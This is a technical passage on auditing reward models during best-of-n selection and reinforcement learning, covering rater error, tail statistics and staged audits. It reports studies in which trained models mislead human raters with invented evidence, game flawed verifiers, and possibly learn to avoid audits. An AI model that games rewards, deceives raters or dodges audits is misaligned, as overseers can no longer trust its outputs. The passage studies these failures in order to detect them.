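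The researchers split each combination's prompts in half to test whether the tail statistic could guide a limit on n. They chose a limit using one half and checked on the other whether it beat n = 32. It clearly did in nine of the 130 cases. The tail statistic predicted these nine with an AUC of 0.983, which is the chance that it ranks a random one of them as riskier than a random one of the other cases.

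Plain ranking accuracy did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. All six failing reward models had accuracies between 39% and 54%, so an ordinary audit would have caught them too. None of the 65 combinations clearly showed the more worrying pattern from the simulations, in which a reward model ranks most pairs well and fails only at the top. But 32 responses per prompt are too few to detect a failure confined to the top 1%.

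The spread of the top scores can be computed without labels, but it was a poor predictor (AUC 0.355), so scores alone cannot replace ratings.

Limiting n only where the tail statistic was negative raised correctness by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations and 9.2 points across the six failing ones. Soft best-of-n, which picks a response at random with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, did about as well after the researchers tuned it on the same labels.

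The results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The eighth of programs that one reward model scored highest was 13 points better than average among Llama 3 8B's programs and 13 points worse than average among Claude 3 Haiku's. A tail audit, like an ordinary one, therefore has to use the starting policy's own responses.

All the labels in this test came from automatic correctness checks. Human raters auditing the top-scoring responses would make mistakes, and they would be likely to misjudge programs that are polished but incorrect.

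### What rater errors do to the curve

Random error in graded ratings averages out, so it doesn't move the curve. With accept-or-reject labels, constant error rates flatten the curve. If raters accept a share $s$ of good responses and $\alpha$ of bad ones at every rank, the measured curve is

$$\alpha+(s-\alpha)\,Q(u)$$

The flattened curve peaks at the same rank as the true curve, and best-of-n quality peaks at the same n. The only effect of the flattening is that the auditor needs more labels.

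Rater error rates that change with the score are more dangerous than constant ones. In the made-up case, suppose raters accept 90% of correct responses. The table compares raters who accept 20% of incorrect responses at every score percentile with raters who accept 20% at the 69th percentile, 50% at the 95th and 80% at the 99th.

| Score percentile | Correct | Accepted, constant error rates | Accepted, raters more easily fooled at the top |
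|---|---|---|---|
| 69th | 70% | 69% | 69% |
| 95th | 48% | 54% | 69% |
| 99th | 11% | 28% | 81% |

A developer relying on the raters in the last column would conclude that quality keeps rising, when it has collapsed. This could easily happen if the reward model was trained on judgments from similar raters.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If the highest-scoring responses are so long or technical that raters guess at random, they will accept about half of them. If 95% of those responses are actually good, the measured curve will turn down where the true curve does not, and the developer will choose an n that is too small.

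### Raters misled by optimized responses

Optimization can change how often raters are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a language model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage. In another, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The researchers knew which answers were correct.

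| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Incorrect answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the model defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence, and its incorrect programs more often passed the tests that people wrote.

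In the programming task, the training reward correlated at 0.59 with people's judgments, and two people's judgments correlated at 0.63, so Spearman's correction gives the reward a validity of 0.74. Actual correctness correlated at only 0.49 with the same judgments, or 0.62 after correction. In an audit, the training reward would therefore have scored higher than a perfect measure of correctness.

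In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the result, because they made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but when they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The figures in the table are therefore poor evidence of what ordinary training does, though they still show that people's error rates can differ greatly between two versions of a model.

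Error rates measured before training are then as misleading for raters as they are for judges. Suppose half of all answers are correct both before and after training, and raters accept 90% of correct ones. With the table's figures for the general reward model, an auditor who reused the old error rates would estimate that 77% of the new answers were correct, so the auditor has to measure the raters' errors again on the new responses.

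### Audits before and during training

An audit before training may indicate what kind of problem to expect. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which reasons mattered, so the researchers knew the true reward for every response. Before training the model against several flawed rewards, they measured each one's selection error, the chance of scoring the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tended to score too high or too low.

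One flawed reward checked only that the cited reasons were sufficient to explain the decision. It had a selection error of 21% and tended to score too high. The model trained on it learned to cite nearly everything, and its true reward fell from 0.73 to about 0.65. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.87. A reward that checked only the stated decision had a selection error of 50% and soon gave every response full marks, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. Training on a language model judge that had a selection error of 9% and scored slightly too low worked as well as training on the exact reward.

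When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with other software and models, mostly the same kinds of failure recurred, but their size differed. The reward that checked for sufficiency caused a drop of 0.22 in the original runs and between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten later ones. A pre-training audit is therefore more useful for identifying which failures to watch for than for predicting how far training can go.

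The zero point of an ordinary reward model's scores is arbitrary, so calling a score "too high" has no direct meaning. A developer can make a similar check by fitting a line that predicts human ratings from scores across most of the audit sample. If the highest-scoring responses have ratings well below the line, the reward model overrates them.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, studied audits during reinforcement learning. They trained with a small reward model and measured quality with two large ones. Without audits, between 41% and 66% of the final gain in score had no matching gain in quality. Quality mostly levelled off instead of falling, which they attribute to the KL penalty. In one run the unmatched share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so a single early check would have been reassuring.

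They then audited a random share of the training responses. An audited response received the large models' score instead of the small model's, minus a penalty if the small model had overrated it by too much. They made the penalty larger when audits were rarer, so the expected penalty was always the same. Language model judges compared the final responses with the starting policy's.

| Audits | Final responses preferred |
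|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| 2% of responses, largest fine | 67.2% |
| 20% of responses, smallest fine | 71.4% |
| Targeted at responses on which two reward models disagreed | 73.1% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, partly because rare, large penalties make training erratic. Targeted audits gave the best result, but they checked about 8% of responses instead of the planned 5%. Per audit, they were no more effective than random audits at a 5% rate. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered a targeted audit, which could mean the language model was learning to avoid these audits, but the difference from random audits was not statistically significant.

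Each run used about 307,000 training responses, so auditing even 5% of them takes about 15,000 judgments, which is easy for a reward model but expensive with human raters. The study supports spreading checks over training and choosing responses at random, but it doesn't show how well a few hundred human ratings would work.

### A staged procedure

A developer with few ratings can combine these methods in stages by auditing, setting a limit, optimizing up to it, then auditing the new responses and revising the limit. In the running example, the lower end of the validity estimate from the first audit of 200 responses supports a limit of n = 5.

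To find out whether n = 16 is safe, the developer generates and scores 1,600 new responses, divides them at random into 100 groups of 16, and has two people rate the top-scoring response in each group. These 200 ratings measure best-of-16 quality directly, without any assumption about the curve. The developer can also mix in some ordinary responses, without telling the raters which are which, to guard against a change in their standards.

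If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the straight-line formula predicts that the winners will average 1.6 points above the original 200 responses. In the worst case consistent with a validity of 0.64, they would average 0.6 points below the originals. The measured difference would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points, which is small enough to distinguish these cases easily. If the winners average 1.4 points higher, the developer can move to n = 16. If they average only 0.3 points higher, quality has probably peaked at a smaller n, and n = 8 is worth testing.

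The next stage might be n = 64, where auditing 100 winners can rule out a collapse but cannot measure a small improvement. The straight line predicts a score only 0.5 points higher than at n = 16, which is about the margin of error for comparing two sets of 100 winners. A developer who cannot see a gain has little reason to generate four times as many samples, and in any case should not go beyond the largest n tested.

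When several values of n look similar, the one with the highest measured quality is probably ahead partly by chance. The developer should choose n on one set of responses and measure its quality on another, as in Gui and colleagues' test.

At every stage, the developer also needs to check whether raters are still reliable on the responses they now see. Experts can examine some of the highest-scoring responses in detail, including some that the ordinary raters liked. If the experts reject many of the ones the raters liked, part of the apparent gain comes from raters making more mistakes.

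Auditing during reinforcement learning requires fresh responses from the current policy at each stage. The developer can set a modest KL limit, train up to it, and compare the new responses with the starting policy's in a blind test. Training continues only if ratings have risen roughly as much as the scores predicted. If scores have risen but ratings have not, the developer can return to an earlier version of the policy or retrain the reward model on the new ratings. A retrained reward model has a new rank-quality curve, so it needs a new audit. That audit needs new ratings, because those used in training are no longer an independent check.
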